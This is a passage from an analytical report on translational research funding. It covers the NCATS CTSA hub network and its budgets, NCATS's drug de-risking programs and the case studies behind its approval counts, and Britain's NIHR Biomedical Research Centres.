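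NCATS also began funding smaller joint projects in 2015. These awards (the U01 in the table) require at least three institutions to work on the same problem, so that hubs stop building the same tools separately. One project produced a national registry that links variants in brain genes to patients' symptoms. In another, six hubs built a shared system for comparing the alerts and prompts that hospital software gives doctors. Such software is usually specific to one hospital, and nobody checks whether it improves patients' health.

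### The 2021 redesign

By 2021 the hubs had a stable role as service providers, and most of NCATS's changes that year were to their funding. It introduced funding tiers, so institutions of different sizes no longer had to fit the same budget. It also aimed to make hubs' funding more secure, because a statistician will not stay at a hub that may lose its grant every few years, and a hub that loses its award has to dismiss a team that took a decade to build. NCATS now guarantees a hub that receives a new institutional award at least 95% of the core resources in its previous one.

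That guarantee has a drawback that NCATS does not discuss. If a hub that wins renewal can lose no more than 5% of its funding, a weak hub that barely qualifies keeps nearly all its money, and little is left to reward the best hubs. The only strong sanction is to refuse renewal, and a funder will hesitate to do that to an institution with dozens of staff and hundreds of studies under way.

Universities used to apply for the hub and its main training programs as one linked package. Since the redesign, they have applied separately for the UM1, K12 and T32. NCATS wanted specialists to review each part and applicants to have more freedom to choose what suited them. A university with excellent services and a mediocre graduate program no longer has to submit both to the same panel. However, it has to prepare more applications, and the different parts of a hub can receive their money at different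 times.

The UM1 application gained a part called Element E, which funds research on problems that slow translation in general. Hubs had mostly helped with other people's studies, but Element E lets them run their own, which brought them closer to translational science as NCATS defines it. For instance, a hub can randomly assign trial sites to two recruitment methods and count how many patients each brings in.

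The change has taken years because each hub switched only when its old award ended. NCATS began paying hubs through the new type of grant in fiscal year 2023. It still had 24 old-type awards in 2025, worth $197 million, and 13 in 2026, and it expects to have none in 2027. A funder that changes a network with long awards should expect to run both systems for about as long as one award lasts, and to wait longer before it can compare their results.

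### The 2026 renewal

On 22 May 2026, the NCATS advisory council unanimously approved NCATS's plans for all seven types of grant in the next round of awards. Only three members attended besides the chair, who is also NCATS's director. Council approval comes before NCATS invites applications and does not commit any money.

The plans keep nearly everything, including the UM1's objectives, with an emphasis on more efficient trials, compatible data systems, community engagement and training. NCATS will put graduate and postdoctoral training into a single funding announcement but still require separate applications, which Mermelstein warned would confuse people. For joint projects, NCATS will return to an earlier form of award because it suits established projects that are ready to be put into practice.

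The three members pressed NCATS on several details. Himmelfarb said the Trial Innovation Network should focus more on its effect on medical practice than on its number of publications, one of the proposed measures of success. Sergio Aguilar-Gaxiola objected to the rule that bars K12 scholars from having pending applications for certain other federal career awards. Staff replied that this was NIH policy and they could not change it. Mermelstein wanted the program to stay broad so that hubs could use their different strengths.

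The minutes record no discussion of whether the country needs 60 hubs, or of what failures would lead a hub to lose its place. The renewal was a natural time to ask these questions, even if they may seem settled after twenty years, because NCATS's director had warned the day before that early projections for 2027 showed a smaller budget.

### Two joint products

A study that involves people needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether the research is ethical. A trial at ten universities used to go through ten boards, which all reviewed the same plan and could each ask for different changes. The SMART IRB platform lets one board review the study for all the sites. Universities agree in advance on terms for relying on one another's boards, so they do not have to negotiate them for each trial.

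NCATS says that the platform has cut approval times from between six and nine months to under three months for 90% of studies, and that it has supported more than 7,000 collaborations since 2018. These savings are large if they hold up, but the two times are not quite comparable. The older figure is a range with no stated share of studies, and the newer one leaves out the slowest tenth. Some of the improvement must also come from an NIH rule that took effect in January 2018, which requires a single review board for most of the multi-site studies the NIH funds in the United States. The rule made universities accept shared review whether or not they liked the platform. It would have been much harder to follow without a ready-made agreement, so the platform and the rule probably made each other more effective. NCATS's director told the council in May that the platform still needed wider adoption.

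The National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C) began in 2020 as a collection of health records from COVID-19 patients and now also covers other diseases. It takes records from the hubs, from a sister network in states that receive little NIH funding, and from other institutions. Hospitals may record the same kidney test under different codes or in different units, so N3C converts the records to a common format. It holds them in a secure central system where approved researchers can work on them. It can also link them to other data sets, which helps when a patient receives care in several places.

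A collection of this kind also lets researchers test whether a predictive model works across hospitals, which no single hospital can do alone. Christopher Hartshorn, who heads the CTSA branch at NCATS, told the council that models built on one institution's records often do well there and much worse elsewhere. NCATS plans a prize competition, which the council also approved, in which teams first develop a method inside N3C and then must show that it works across several health systems. N3C's value for this purpose depends on accurate conversion to the common format, since an error in translating one hospital's codes would look the same as a model failing at that hospital.

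### The money since 2023

NCATS received $923.3 million in fiscal year 2023 and $928.3 million in 2024. The table gives the later figures, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | NCATS | CTSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 928.3 | 629.6 |
| 2026 | 942.3 | 629.6 |
| 2027, administration's request | 873.3 | 583.5 |
| 2027, House committee bill | 954.3 | 629.6 |

The request would cut both budgets by 7.3%. It would also pay continuing NCATS grants 10% less than the amounts already promised, and limit indirect costs to 15%. Indirect costs are what the government adds to a research grant for buildings and administration, and many medical schools have negotiated rates above 50%. A grant with $5 million of direct costs brings a university another $2.75 million at a rate of 55%, but only $750,000 at 15%.

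Congress has shown little interest in cuts of this size. In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on a party-line vote. The bill would keep CTSA funding level and raise NCATS's budget by $12 million. These figures come from *News from the Hill* (2026), a newsletter of the Association for Clinical and Translational Science (ACTS), whose members include many hub researchers. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 16 November. It would add $500 million to the NIH's total budget, according to the American Institute of Biological Sciences' *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026).

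As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a spending law for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December. According to AACI (2026), an association of cancer centres, Congress can then either finish the 2027 bills or extend current funding into January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Even if CTSA gets $629.6 million again, it will be the third year at that figure, and salaries and laboratory supplies will have become more expensive.

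NCATS has also risked losing its separate existence. The administration's 2026 budget request proposed merging the NIH's 27 institutes and centres into eight, but Congress did not enact the plan. *Senate advances HHS funding bill that rejects Trump's proposed cuts* reported that the Senate committee's bill for that year kept all 27. The House committee's bill for 2027 again rejected a wider reorganisation of the health department, according to COSSA, a group of social science associations. A merger need not end the CTSA program, which has already moved once, from the National Center for Research Resources to NCATS. The hubs depend more on CTSA having its own budget line than on which institute manages it.

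A budget line protects the program as a whole better than it protects any one hub. In August 2025 Clinical Research Forum surveyed the 60 funded hubs about delays and cuts, and 41 replied. Twenty-six said the NIH had reduced their main hub award, by between $40,000 and $1.3 million a year. Most of the cuts were between 2% and 7%, and the largest was 13%. The forum attributes the cuts to the administration's decision to remove work on diversity and health equity from grants the NIH had already awarded. Several award notices also arrived between 36 days and four months late. The four-month delay led to furloughs and reduced hours at one institution.

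The forum campaigns for the program, and hubs that had lost money had more reason to answer its survey. But even if none of the 19 hubs that did not reply had been cut, 26 of 60, or 43%, would still have lost money. The forum predicts that cuts will make researchers less competitive for grants and drive away industry partners, but it offers no data on either. It also calculates that a hub losing $1.3 million a year from the third year of a seven-year award will lose $5.2 million, which counts only four of the five remaining years.

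### Choices for a designer

Having more hubs leaves less money for each. Dividing the 2026 budget by 60 gives about $10.5 million per hub, and the true average is lower because the budget also pays for the national centres and joint projects. With 20 hubs, each could have three times as much and employ specialists in fields where most hubs now have one person or none. One argument for having many hubs is that they can reach more patients. The kidney trial needed ten hospitals, and people in rural areas rarely travel to a distant university to join a study. Another is political, since a program with hubs across the country has supporters in many congressional delegations. When NCATS's director appeared before a Senate subcommittee in May 2026, she noted strong interest in rural health and described what the hubs do for rural communities.

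A trial site needs only a coordinator, a doctor who will recruit patients, and access to someone else's statistician, so it does not have to be a full hub. A founder with a limited budget could fund a few well-staffed hubs and pay many partner hospitals a modest sum to take part in trials. The existing program does some of this through the partners that hubs bring into their applications. Moving to this design now would be harder than starting with it, because forty universities would have to give up an award they expect to keep.

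Common rules are justified where work crosses from one institution to another. Shared ethics review fails if a few large universities insist on their own terms, and pooled health records are of little use if every hospital keeps its own codes. Much of a hub's other work stays within its region. One hub may serve farm communities and another a dense city, so they don't need to run the same outreach program or give pilot grants of the same size. The founder of a network can therefore make the joint agreements a condition of the award from the start and leave the rest to the hubs. The CTSA program set up its hubs first, then spent much of its second decade persuading established institutions to adopt common arrangements.

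Services and research draw on the same CTSA budget, which has not grown. If a hub moves a statistician to an Element E project, some investigators wait longer for help. Services bring quick, local benefits. Research on translation may produce nothing, but a method that shortens every trial by a month is worth more than the help one hub can give its own investigators. Most of that benefit goes to other institutions, as with a better toxicity test, so the funder should reserve money for research, as NCATS did with Element E. It should then require other hubs to test the method, because a recruitment technique that succeeds at one university may have worked only because of a gifted coordinator.

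Governance has moved from the hubs towards NCATS since 2013. Self-government kept the hubs committed to the joint work, but a committee of sixty equals struggles to stop anything that one of its members likes. A funder can set priorities and enforce a common agreement, but it can also pass on sudden policy changes from above. Hubs in the 2025 survey complained that the cuts differed from hub to hub "despite all of us doing highly similar work", and that they had no part in the discussions. Their program officers often had to revise their own instructions or ask their superiors what the rules were. A founder who wants central steering without that risk should write into the award how much the funder may cut it mid-term, for what reasons and with how much notice.

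## Taking stalled drug candidates forward with public money

Besides funding the CTSA hubs, NCATS runs its own laboratories in the Division of Preclinical Innovation, where the equivalent of about 125 full-time staff work directly on drug candidates. Many of these candidates have no commercial backer. Matthew Hall, the division's director, told NCATS's advisory council in May 2026 that the division had contributed to 58 INDs and four drug approvals.

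### What de-risking changes

When an agency de-risks a drug, the public bears the loss if the compound turns out to be toxic, and a company can step in if it does not. Suppose that preparing a compound for its first human trial costs $5 million and succeeds half the time. The trials that follow cost $30 million, 15% of the drugs that enter them win approval, and an approved drug is worth $250 million to its owner. A company that starts at the beginning should expect to lose money (figures in millions of dollars):

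0.5 × (0.15 × 250 − 30) − 5 = −1.25

Once an agency has prepared the compound successfully, the same company can expect to gain 0.15 × 250 − 30, or $7.5 million, so it has a reason to take over. The total cost has not fallen. The agency has to pay for two compounds, on average, to get one that is ready, so it spends $10 million to create an opportunity worth $7.5 million. This spending is worthwhile only if patients gain at least $2.5 million in benefits that the owner cannot charge for.

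The agency can also pay for work that the company would have done anyway. If the approved drug were worth $300 million, the company could expect to gain $2.5 million by starting alone, and the agency's work would only add to the company's profit.

### From a promising compound to an IND

Two NCATS programs do most of this preparation. Therapeutics for Rare and Neglected Diseases (TRND) develops drugs jointly with outside partners. Bridging Interventional Development Gaps (BrIDGs), formerly called RAID, arranges specific studies for researchers who already have a finished compound for a rare or common disease. Both programs give their partners data, materials and expert help rather than grants.

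| Step | What it establishes | TRND | BrIDGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Which version of the compound would make the best drug | NCATS chemists | Not offered |
| Pharmacokinetics | How much of the drug reaches the body's tissues, and for how long | NCATS staff, with contractors where needed | Contractors |
| Toxicology | Which doses cause harm, and to which organs | NCATS staff plan it; contractors run the large animal studies | Contractors |
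| Manufacturing | Whether someone can make the drug reliably and store it | Mostly contractors | Contractors, usually only for phase I supplies |
| IND application | Whether a human trial may begin | NCATS staff help prepare it | The investigator prepares it, with some advice |

A compound that works in a dish is rarely good enough to be a drug. Chemists change one part of the molecule at a time and test each version to learn which parts matter. TRND usually wants this information for at least two structurally different families of compounds before it takes on a project. If one family proves toxic, the team can turn to the other.

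Toxicology starts with quick laboratory tests. The Ames test exposes bacteria to the compound to see whether it causes mutations, and the hERG test checks whether it blocks a channel in heart cells, which can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Contractors then give a range of doses to a rodent and a non-rodent species under Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on methods and record-keeping that lets regulators rely on the results. These animal studies need material close to what patients will receive, so a manufacturing delay can hold them up.

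The IND application combines these results with a plan for the first trial. The FDA has 30 days to object. Clearance means the agency considers the trial's risks acceptable, but it is little evidence of whether the drug works.

NCATS relies heavily on contractors because few projects need the same equipment at the same time. Its 2026 budget includes $105 million for research and development contracts across the whole centre, and the administration wants to cut that to $92 million in 2027, according to NCATS's budget request. A public development team like this does some laboratory work itself and buys the rest, so it needs people who can judge the quality of a contractor's toxicology report.

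### Choosing projects and handing them over

A group that wants to work with TRND sends an abstract and discusses the project with staff by phone. If the project is eligible, the group submits a full proposal. NCATS assesses proposals for scientific merit, feasibility, available resources and fit with its other projects. It sometimes consults other NIH institutes and outside drug developers.

An earlier call for proposals, NCATS's *Solicitation for Collaborative Projects*, required applicants to explain why companies were unwilling to fund the drug in its current state. They also had to estimate how likely an outside organisation was to adopt it once the FDA had cleared the IND. Both questions are necessary, but few projects have good answers to both, because clearance hardly makes a drug for forty patients more profitable, and a drug with a large market may not need public help.

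Once TRND accepts a project, TRND staff compare the existing data with what the FDA will require and list the missing studies. A TRND manager leads a joint team, which sets milestones and the points at which it will decide whether to continue. TRND can end a project that misses its milestones or deadlines.

TRND's early record shows why a founder should write down the reason each project ended. By December 2011 TRND had started 15 projects and discontinued one, according to BioCentury's *TRND take two* (2011). An NIH annual report copied by the grants database Grantome describes four discontinued projects, at least two of which were not failures. A project on the parasitic disease schistosomiasis missed its milestones, but one on another parasite, giardia, ended after meeting them. The partner on a fragile X syndrome project changed its business strategy, and the partner on a Duchenne muscular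 dystrophy project no longer needed TRND's help.

Partners keep the patents they bring. In a TRND project, however, NCATS scientists often help invent improvements, so the partner can expect to share ownership of those with the government. The Bayh-Dole Act normally lets government contractors keep rights to their inventions, but BrIDGs generally uses a formal exception to prevent its contractors from doing so, as NCATS's *Intellectual Property and BrIDGs* explains. Otherwise, a firm hired to test a drug's stability could own some of the rights to the drug, which would put off investors. If the NIH files for a patent on a contractor's invention, it may let the partner negotiate an exclusive licence, provided the partner signed a collaboration agreement before the work began.

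Even small legal changes can slow such deals. In *Technology Transfer Magic Sauce Ingredients*, Balakrishnan, Vepa, Erwin-Cohen and colleagues (2026), who work in NCATS's licensing office, describe a change that, from 2019, required the NIH to publish a notice before giving many partners exclusive rights to a joint invention. NCATS and other NIH staff wrote a new type of agreement that avoided the delay, and almost 40 collaborations have since used it. Outside partners now manage nearly 60% of NCATS's patents.

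TRND usually aims to license a project, once the FDA has cleared the IND, to an organisation that will complete the trials. Sometimes that organisation is a start-up. NCATS and Massachusetts General Hospital spent several years improving a toxic early compound for fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, a disease in which bone grows where it should not. The hospital then created a company, Keros, which ran the first trials and went public in April 2020.

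BrIDGs ends its support earlier and doesn't pay for any trials, according to NCATS's *Considerations for BrIDGs Collaborators*. In one project, it arranged the manufacturing and toxicology for a University of California, San Francisco treatment for Niemann-Pick disease type C, a fatal inherited disorder. The university's investigator filed an IND in December 2017, and the FDA cleared it. NCATS then closed the collaboration, though the investigator still needed money for a trial. The NIH has tried to fill this funding gap with awards that pay for early trials at the partner's institution while NCATS scientists stay on the project.

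TRND therefore suits a team that understands a rare disease but has never developed a drug. BrIDGs is cheaper for NCATS and suits an experienced investigator who lacks only a few studies or a batch of clinical-grade material. BrIDGs projects cover a range of conditions, and *Building bridges* in Drug Discovery News reports three from January 2014, on radiation sickness, an inherited blood disorder and brain injury after cardiac arrest.

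### Kebilidi: completing the evidence for a gene therapy

Children with aromatic L-amino acid decarboxylase (AADC) deficiency lack an enzyme needed to make dopamine and serotonin. In the severe form, many never learn to hold up their heads. The gene therapy Kebilidi uses a harmless virus to carry a working copy of the enzyme's gene into brain cells. A surgeon infuses it into the putamen, a brain region that helps control movement.

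Doctors at National Taiwan University had treated children with the gene therapy before the American company Agilis Biotherapeutics took it up, and in 2012 they reported improvements in their first four patients. Those results showed that the idea could work, but Agilis still needed the evidence that regulators require for a commercial product, including where the virus travels in the body, whether it causes harm, and whether every batch is the same. NCATS scientists produced key parts of this evidence. PTC Therapeutics then bought Agilis and took the therapy through the approval process.

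European and British regulators approved it in 2022, and the FDA followed in November 2024. The American trial treated 13 children and had no control group. After 48 weeks, 8 of the 12 children still being assessed had gained a new motor skill, such as sitting without help, which untreated children with the severe form rarely do. The FDA granted accelerated approval, so PTC still has to confirm that the benefit lasts.

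The FDA also gave PTC a priority review voucher, which entitles its holder to a faster review of another drug. Congress created these vouchers to reward companies that develop treatments for rare childhood diseases. PTC sold its voucher for $150 million, so it had a large commercial incentive in addition to NCATS's help. NCATS filled a specific gap, but it is hard to know whether PTC or Agilis would otherwise have paid for the same studies.

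### MMA-101: restarting what a company gave up

The gene therapy for methylmalonic acidemia (MMA), now called MMA-101, started in an NIH laboratory. Charles Venditti's team at the National Human Genome Research Institute had studied the disease since 2003, following patients for two decades to learn how it progresses. In 2016 the team began working with Selecta Biosciences on a treatment that uses a virus to carry a working gene to the liver. They tested it in mice, and the FDA cleared an investigational new drug application (IND). In 2023, weeks before the first patient was due to be treated, Selecta stopped the project for financial reasons and withdrew the IND.

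Selecta gave the NIH two batches of the therapy, laboratory materials and its regulatory files. NCATS assessed whether the project could continue and what might go wrong, then committed about $2.2 million over five years, according to its *New Path for a Gene Therapy Trial at NIH*. That figure doesn't include Selecta's earlier work making the drug, or the trial staff, patient care and safety monitoring that several other NIH institutes are providing.

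A donated drug still needs a lot of work. NCATS had to resume stability testing of the stored batches and set up the laboratory tests that measure the therapy's effects again. The team also updated the regulatory documents and revised the trial. In November 2024 NCATS expected the trial to begin in autumn 2025, but it did not submit the new IND until 8 April 2026. The FDA cleared it on 8 May, according to NCATS's *FDA Clears IND for Gene Therapy Candidate to Treat Rare Metabolic Disorder* (2026). The trial will give children and adolescents a single intravenous dose and mainly assess safety.

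MMA-101 would probably have remained stalled without the NIH, which makes it a better candidate for public money than a drug that several companies want. But clearance does not remove the reason Selecta left. If the trial goes well, someone will have to pay for more batches, a larger study and an application for approval, for a very small market. A founder who plans to rescue abandoned drugs should decide in advance whether public funding will continue at that point.

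### Shared platforms for gene therapy

Many rare diseases come from a fault in a single gene, but few have enough patients to support a separate development program. NCATS's Platform Vector Gene Therapy project uses the same virus and manufacturing methods for several diseases, changing only the gene inside, so that some of the safety and manufacturing evidence from one therapy can support the next. The project publishes its regulatory documents for others to copy.

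The Bespoke Gene Therapy Consortium, a partnership of public agencies and companies, has a similar aim and has written a public guide to developing such therapies. One of its therapies treats multiple sulfatase deficiency, whose patients live about 13 years on average. In July 2026 the FDA cleared the therapy for a first human trial sponsored by NCATS, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *FDA clears IND for investigational SUMF1 gene therapy in multiple sulfatase deficiency* (2026).

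Gene editing could make shared development even faster. In 2025 an NIH-supported team treated a baby, known as KJ, for an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. They designed and delivered an editing therapy for his mutation within about six months of his diagnosis. Teams could adapt the same components to other mutations, although one patient is too few to tell how often that will work.

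A platform suits a group of diseases that share a technical solution. It makes little sense for one unusual drug, because building shared methods costs more than developing a single product. A platform's backers should measure how much time and money each new therapy needs compared with the one before.

### New uses for shelved compounds

Companies abandon many drugs that are safe enough to give to people. Some don't work well enough against the original disease, and others no longer fit the company's plans. A researcher who finds a new use for one can often skip the chemistry, most of the toxicology and the first safety trials. The main uncertainty is whether the drug works against the new disease.

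In 2012, NCATS opened a program to match stalled drug candidates with academic researchers. Eight companies took part and published in advance the intellectual property terms they would accept, so universities knew those terms before negotiations began. The following year, the NIH awarded $12.7 million to nine projects.

One publicly funded project tested saracatinib, which AstraZeneca had developed as a cancer drug. Stephen Strittmatter's laboratory at Yale had found that clumps of amyloid-beta, the protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, activate an enzyme called Fyn in brain cells and damage the connections between them. Saracatinib blocks Fyn. In mice with a form of the disease, it restored memory and some of the lost connections.

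Van Dyck, Nygaard and colleagues published the trial in *JAMA Neurology* in 2019. They enrolled 159 people with mild Alzheimer's disease whose brain scans showed amyloid, and randomly assigned 79 to saracatinib and 80 to a placebo for 52 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who received the drug. The main measure was how fast glucose use declined in the brain regions the disease affects, since a slower decline would suggest that brain cells were surviving better.

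Saracatinib made no difference to that decline and did not improve memory, thinking or daily functioning. Stomach and bowel problems, mostly diarrhoea, affected 48% of those taking the drug and 29% of those on placebo, and 21 people stopped taking saracatinib while 11 stopped the placebo. Blood levels of the drug reached the investigators' target, so the dose was not too low by their standard. A higher dose might have worked, but the side effects would have made it hard to give.

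The program worked as intended, giving researchers a drug ready for patients and producing a clear answer six years after the award. A company starting with a new Fyn inhibitor would have needed years of chemistry and animal studies before it could run the same trial. But an existing compound is no more likely to work than a new one if the theory about the disease is wrong. Vagelos had predicted a low success rate for such searches, and this trial supports his prediction, though one failure is weak evidence about the rate.

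### The British scheme with AstraZeneca

Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council had announced a similar arrangement with AstraZeneca in December 2011. The company offered 22 compounds to academics, who proposed new uses for them, and the council set aside up to £10 million for the research. AstraZeneca kept its rights to the compounds, while universities would own their new findings. In October 2012 the council awarded about £7 million to 15 projects. Eight included trials in patients, and the other seven were laboratory or animal studies.

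Danson, Mulvey and colleagues tested saracatinib again, against pain from cancer that had spread to bone, and reported in 2019 that their small exploratory trial had found no significant pain relief. In 2014 the council widened the scheme to six more companies. The scheme had shown that firms would share compounds and that academics would find uses worth testing, but because it aims at new medicines, it has to be judged by the results of the later trials.

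The British and American programs both relied on companies to choose which compounds to offer. A firm has little reason to give away a compound it still considers valuable, and academics cannot easily tell what it has kept back. A funder can improve the selection by asking companies why they dropped each compound. For example, a drug that failed because it never reached the brain is a poor choice for Alzheimer's disease but may be a good one for asthma.

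### Why four in 58 is not a success rate

The 58 INDs have led to four approvals so far, a rate of 6.9% that could rise because many of the projects are still running. For comparison, Insel told Congress that 10% of drugs entering human trials reach the market. When a council member asked in May 2026 what share of INDs led to approvals, Hall gave no percentage and said that many candidates were still in development.

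Suppose an agency obtains four INDs a year for 14 years, or 56 in all, and 10% of them lead to an approval eight years later. Only the 24 INDs from the first six years have had enough time, so the agency should expect 2.4 approvals so far. Dividing those approvals by all 56 INDs gives a success rate of 4.3%, less than half the true rate.

Counting only finished projects would overstate the failure rate, because failures often come sooner than approvals. An evaluator has to group projects by the year of their IND and follow each group for the same length of time. TRND only began in 2009, and NCATS says in *Our Impact on Drug Discovery and Development* that developing a drug can take up to 15 years.

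Several of the division's projects had reached late stages by May 2026. RUC-4, a drug for heart attacks, had produced good results in a phase III trial. European regulators were considering a treatment for sleeping sickness, and the FDA was reviewing cyclodextrin, a sugar-based compound for Niemann-Pick disease type C. A few approvals could change the 6.9% figure considerably.

An IND is also a weak measure of progress on its own, because the number of clearances can rise without any patient getting a new drug. The FDA cleared the MMA therapy twice, once for Selecta and once for the NIH, and nobody had received it by the second clearance.

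The approvals, by contrast, make the agency's part look larger than it was. The FDA approved vamorolone, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in October 2023. TRND's early studies reduced the risk for investors and were "vital", according to the NIH Intramural Research Program's *A new drug to treat Duchenne muscular dystrophy with fewer side effects*. But the drug's developer, ReveraGen BioPharma, also relied on investment from patient foundations (NIH, 2026). The NIH's neurology institute, NINDS, lists more funders, including its own small business program, two other NIH institutes and the Muscular Dystrophy Association. If each contributor counted vamorolone as its own success, the same drug would be counted five or more times.

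NCATS has given inconsistent counts of its approvals. In November 2024 it listed three approved drugs and one gene therapy, but in its budget request for 2027 it described Kebilidi as the division's third approval. With so few approvals, one more raises the apparent approval rate from about 5% to about 7%, so NCATS should publish the list and describe what it did for each drug.

Industry approval rates vary with the type of drug. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization calculated that drug programs entering phase I between 2011 and 2020 had a 7.9% chance of approval, or 17% for rare diseases. NCATS works mostly on rare diseases, so the higher figure seems the fairer comparison. But its projects also include new uses for old drugs, whose safety is better known, and gene therapies, which may have quite different odds.

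For a proper comparison, NCATS would have to publish the date, type of therapy and current status of every project, including those it stopped before an IND. An evaluator could then match them with company projects of the same kind and age, and measure both success rates from the first patient's first dose. Selection would still complicate the result, because TRND takes on drugs that companies have declined, which should lower its success rate, but also rejects weak proposals, which should raise it. A 7% success rate on drugs that nobody else would have developed could also be worth more to the public than a 17% rate on drugs that companies would have brought to market anyway.

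## Placing translation in hospitals or in shared facilities: NIHR and EATRIS

NCATS develops drug candidates in its own laboratories and hires contractors for much of the rest. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) funds research in and for the National Health Service (NHS). It pays for Biomedical Research Centres inside hospitals, where the doctors who treat patients also test new treatments on them. EATRIS, a European infrastructure, directs researchers and companies to facilities that institutes across Europe already run, and has no laboratories of its own.

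### Cooksey's two gaps

In March 2006 the British government asked David Cooksey, a venture capitalist, to review how it paid for health research. The Medical Research Council (MRC) mainly funded basic science, and the Department of Health funded research related to medical practice. *A review of UK health research funding* (Cooksey, 2006) described two gaps in translation. The first was between research and the development of new products or treatments, and the second was between those products or treatments and everyday medical practice. For example, a new type of scan that nobody has tried on a patient falls in the first gap, and a proven scan that most hospitals don't offer falls in the second.

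Cooksey blamed the first gap partly on how funders chose projects. Peer reviewers accepted or rejected proposals outright, which suited basic science, but a plan for a clinical study often needs several revisions with a statistician or a pharmacist before it is worth funding. Translational work also tends to involve several disciplines and to appear in specialist journals, so reviewers gave each contributor less credit for it. Doctors who did research were also at a disadvantage because their employers rarely considered their clinical work and research together.

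On the second gap, Cooksey drew on an internal Department of Health paper about how technologies spread. Anyone can buy a device, but the knowledge needed to use it well often passes only through contact with people who have used it. This is a good reason to put translation inside hospitals, but it also means that other hospitals won't automatically learn what the first one learns.

NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, were under heavy pressure to meet targets for treating patients, and Cooksey warned that they might spend research money on front-line care. The government had just ring-fenced the Department of Health's research budget, and he wanted audits to protect the money within each trust as well. Outside the ring fence, a general training budget paid £58.4 million a year towards the salaries of doctors training as researchers. That budget had shrunk substantially that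 year, putting their posts at risk.

UKRI's *Office for strategic coordination of health research* explains that the government accepted Cooksey's proposal for an office of that name to join up the work of the MRC and NIHR. The Biomedical Research Centres came from an earlier NHS research strategy, not from Cooksey, and prospective centres were already bidding for building money when he reported. The centres deal mostly with the first gap he identified.

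### How a hospital and a university share an award

NIHR funds 20 centres. Their current contracts run from December 2022 to March 2028 and are worth around £840 million (Mahon, Littlewood and Hex, 2026, *The Added Value of NIHR Biomedical Research Centres*). That averages about £8 million a year for each centre, but the awards differ widely. UCLPartners' *Multimillion investment announced for world-class research for patients* reports that Moorfields, an eye hospital in London, received £20 million and University College London Hospitals £90 million.

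An NHS trust hosts each centre in partnership with a university. Pathology in Practice's *NIHR announces 800million funding for biomedical research centres* lists all 20 pairs. A university can partner with more than one trust, as University College London does with a general hospital trust, a children's hospital and Moorfields Eye Hospital.

The money has to be spent on research in people or on human tissue. Oxford BRC's *Guidance for EOI Applicants* (2026), written for researchers who want to join Oxford's next bid, explains that the award pays for staff and core research facilities for studies from the first test in humans to the equivalent of a phase II trial. It does not pay for university laboratories or animal research, so a researcher whose compound still needs toxicology has to find that money elsewhere. Support from a British centre therefore starts at roughly the point where NCATS's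 BrIDGs program stops. The centre can fund projects but should contribute no more than £50,000 to any study for which it is the main funder.

Mahon, Littlewood and Hex (2026) describe a project that suits this design in a companion report subtitled *Productivity Assessment*. About 5% of people with high blood pressure have a small growth on one adrenal gland that releases too much of a hormone, and removing or destroying the growth can cure them. Researchers at the Cambridge, Barts and University College London Hospitals centres developed a tracer that makes the growth visible on a PET scan, so doctors can destroy it in an outpatient procedure. In a trial, the procedure cured 43% of patients. The project needed scanners, people with the condition and doctors willing to try something new, all of which a large teaching hospital has. The researchers are now seeking funding to commercialise the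 technique.

### Competition every five years

Trusts and universities have to win their awards again in open competition each round. Manchester lost in the first round. Attwood's *South secures research cash* quotes the Department of Health's reply that "not all applicants could be successful". Manchester has since won a centre, and the current round added one in Exeter.

Established centres can lose all their centre funding. Guy's and St Thomas' in London, with King's College London, won funding in the first competition. In 2016 it won another £64.4 million over five years, according to Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust's *Biomedical Research Centre funding announced* (2016), but it is not among the 20 current centres. A Liverpool trust also lost its centre's funding after an unsuccessful bid, as HSJ's *Royal Liverpool and Broadgreen to lose BRC funding* reports. NCATS, by contrast,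 guarantees a CTSA hub that wins a new award at least 95% of its previous core resources. Britain's system makes the funder's threat to withdraw money credible to hospitals, but it also means that a research nurse at a good centre can't count on having a job in six years' time.

The next round will be smaller, at £600 million for 2028 to 2033, with no more than £50 million for any centre, according to pharmaphorum's *£600m funding call opens for UK biomedical research centres*. Applications closed on 17 September 2026, and the new contracts start on 1 April 2028. The 2016 round was worth £816 million, according to the government's *New £816 million investment in health research*, so the total will have fallen by about a quarter in twelve years, before adjusting for inflation. The cut from 2028 is £240 million compared with the £840 million in current contracts. HSJ's *‘Vital’ NHS research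 centres face funding cut* puts it at up to £187 million, probably because it uses the original awards, which came to nearly £800 million before NIHR extended the contracts by four months.

The largest centres will lose the most funding under the cap. University College London Hospitals will lose at least £40 million of its £90 million. Oxford won £57 million in 2007, £95.5 million in 2012 and £114 million in 2017, according to *A large National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) Biomedical Research Centre facilitates*, a study of the centre's publications. Under the cap, Oxford can no longer win as much as it did in 2007.

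NIHR is also setting aside £260 million for Strategic Infrastructure Partnerships, worth between £6 million and £15 million each. In each partnership, several centres, other parts of the research network and companies will work together on one large problem, starting with the move of care from hospitals into the community. Together with the £600 million, this is slightly more than the current contracts are worth, so NIHR appears to be moving money from individual hospitals to joint work. The CTSA program made a similar change when it began funding national trial centres.

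Oxford asked its researchers to submit proposals for its bid by 22 May 2026, almost two years before the money would arrive. A steering committee chooses among the proposals and may ask applicants to change their plans so that the parts of the bid fit together. Oxford's current research themes have an average budget of £5 million. In the next round, each theme must pass some of its budget to institutions outside the city, and nobody may lead a theme for more than two terms or ten years, whichever is longer.

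### What the centres report about themselves

When NIHR announced the current round, it said that in nine years its centres had supported almost 60,000 studies, published 55,000 papers and generated more than 11,800 patents and 85 spin-out companies. NIHR's own totals do not show how many of the studies would have happened without a centre, or how many changed how patients were treated.

NIHR also said that the centres had "leveraged" nearly £9 billion from other organisations. The rules make a large figure likely, because a centre that can put only £50,000 into a study must get most of the money elsewhere. Mahon and colleagues warn that such totals don't show how much of the money NIHR attracted and how much would have come anyway. They calculate that the centres and some smaller research units received £6.03 from other sources for every £1 from NIHR between 2019 and 2024. But they use £6.76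 billion as both the funding from other sources and the total funding. If that total includes NIHR's £1.12 billion, the correct figure is about £5.03.

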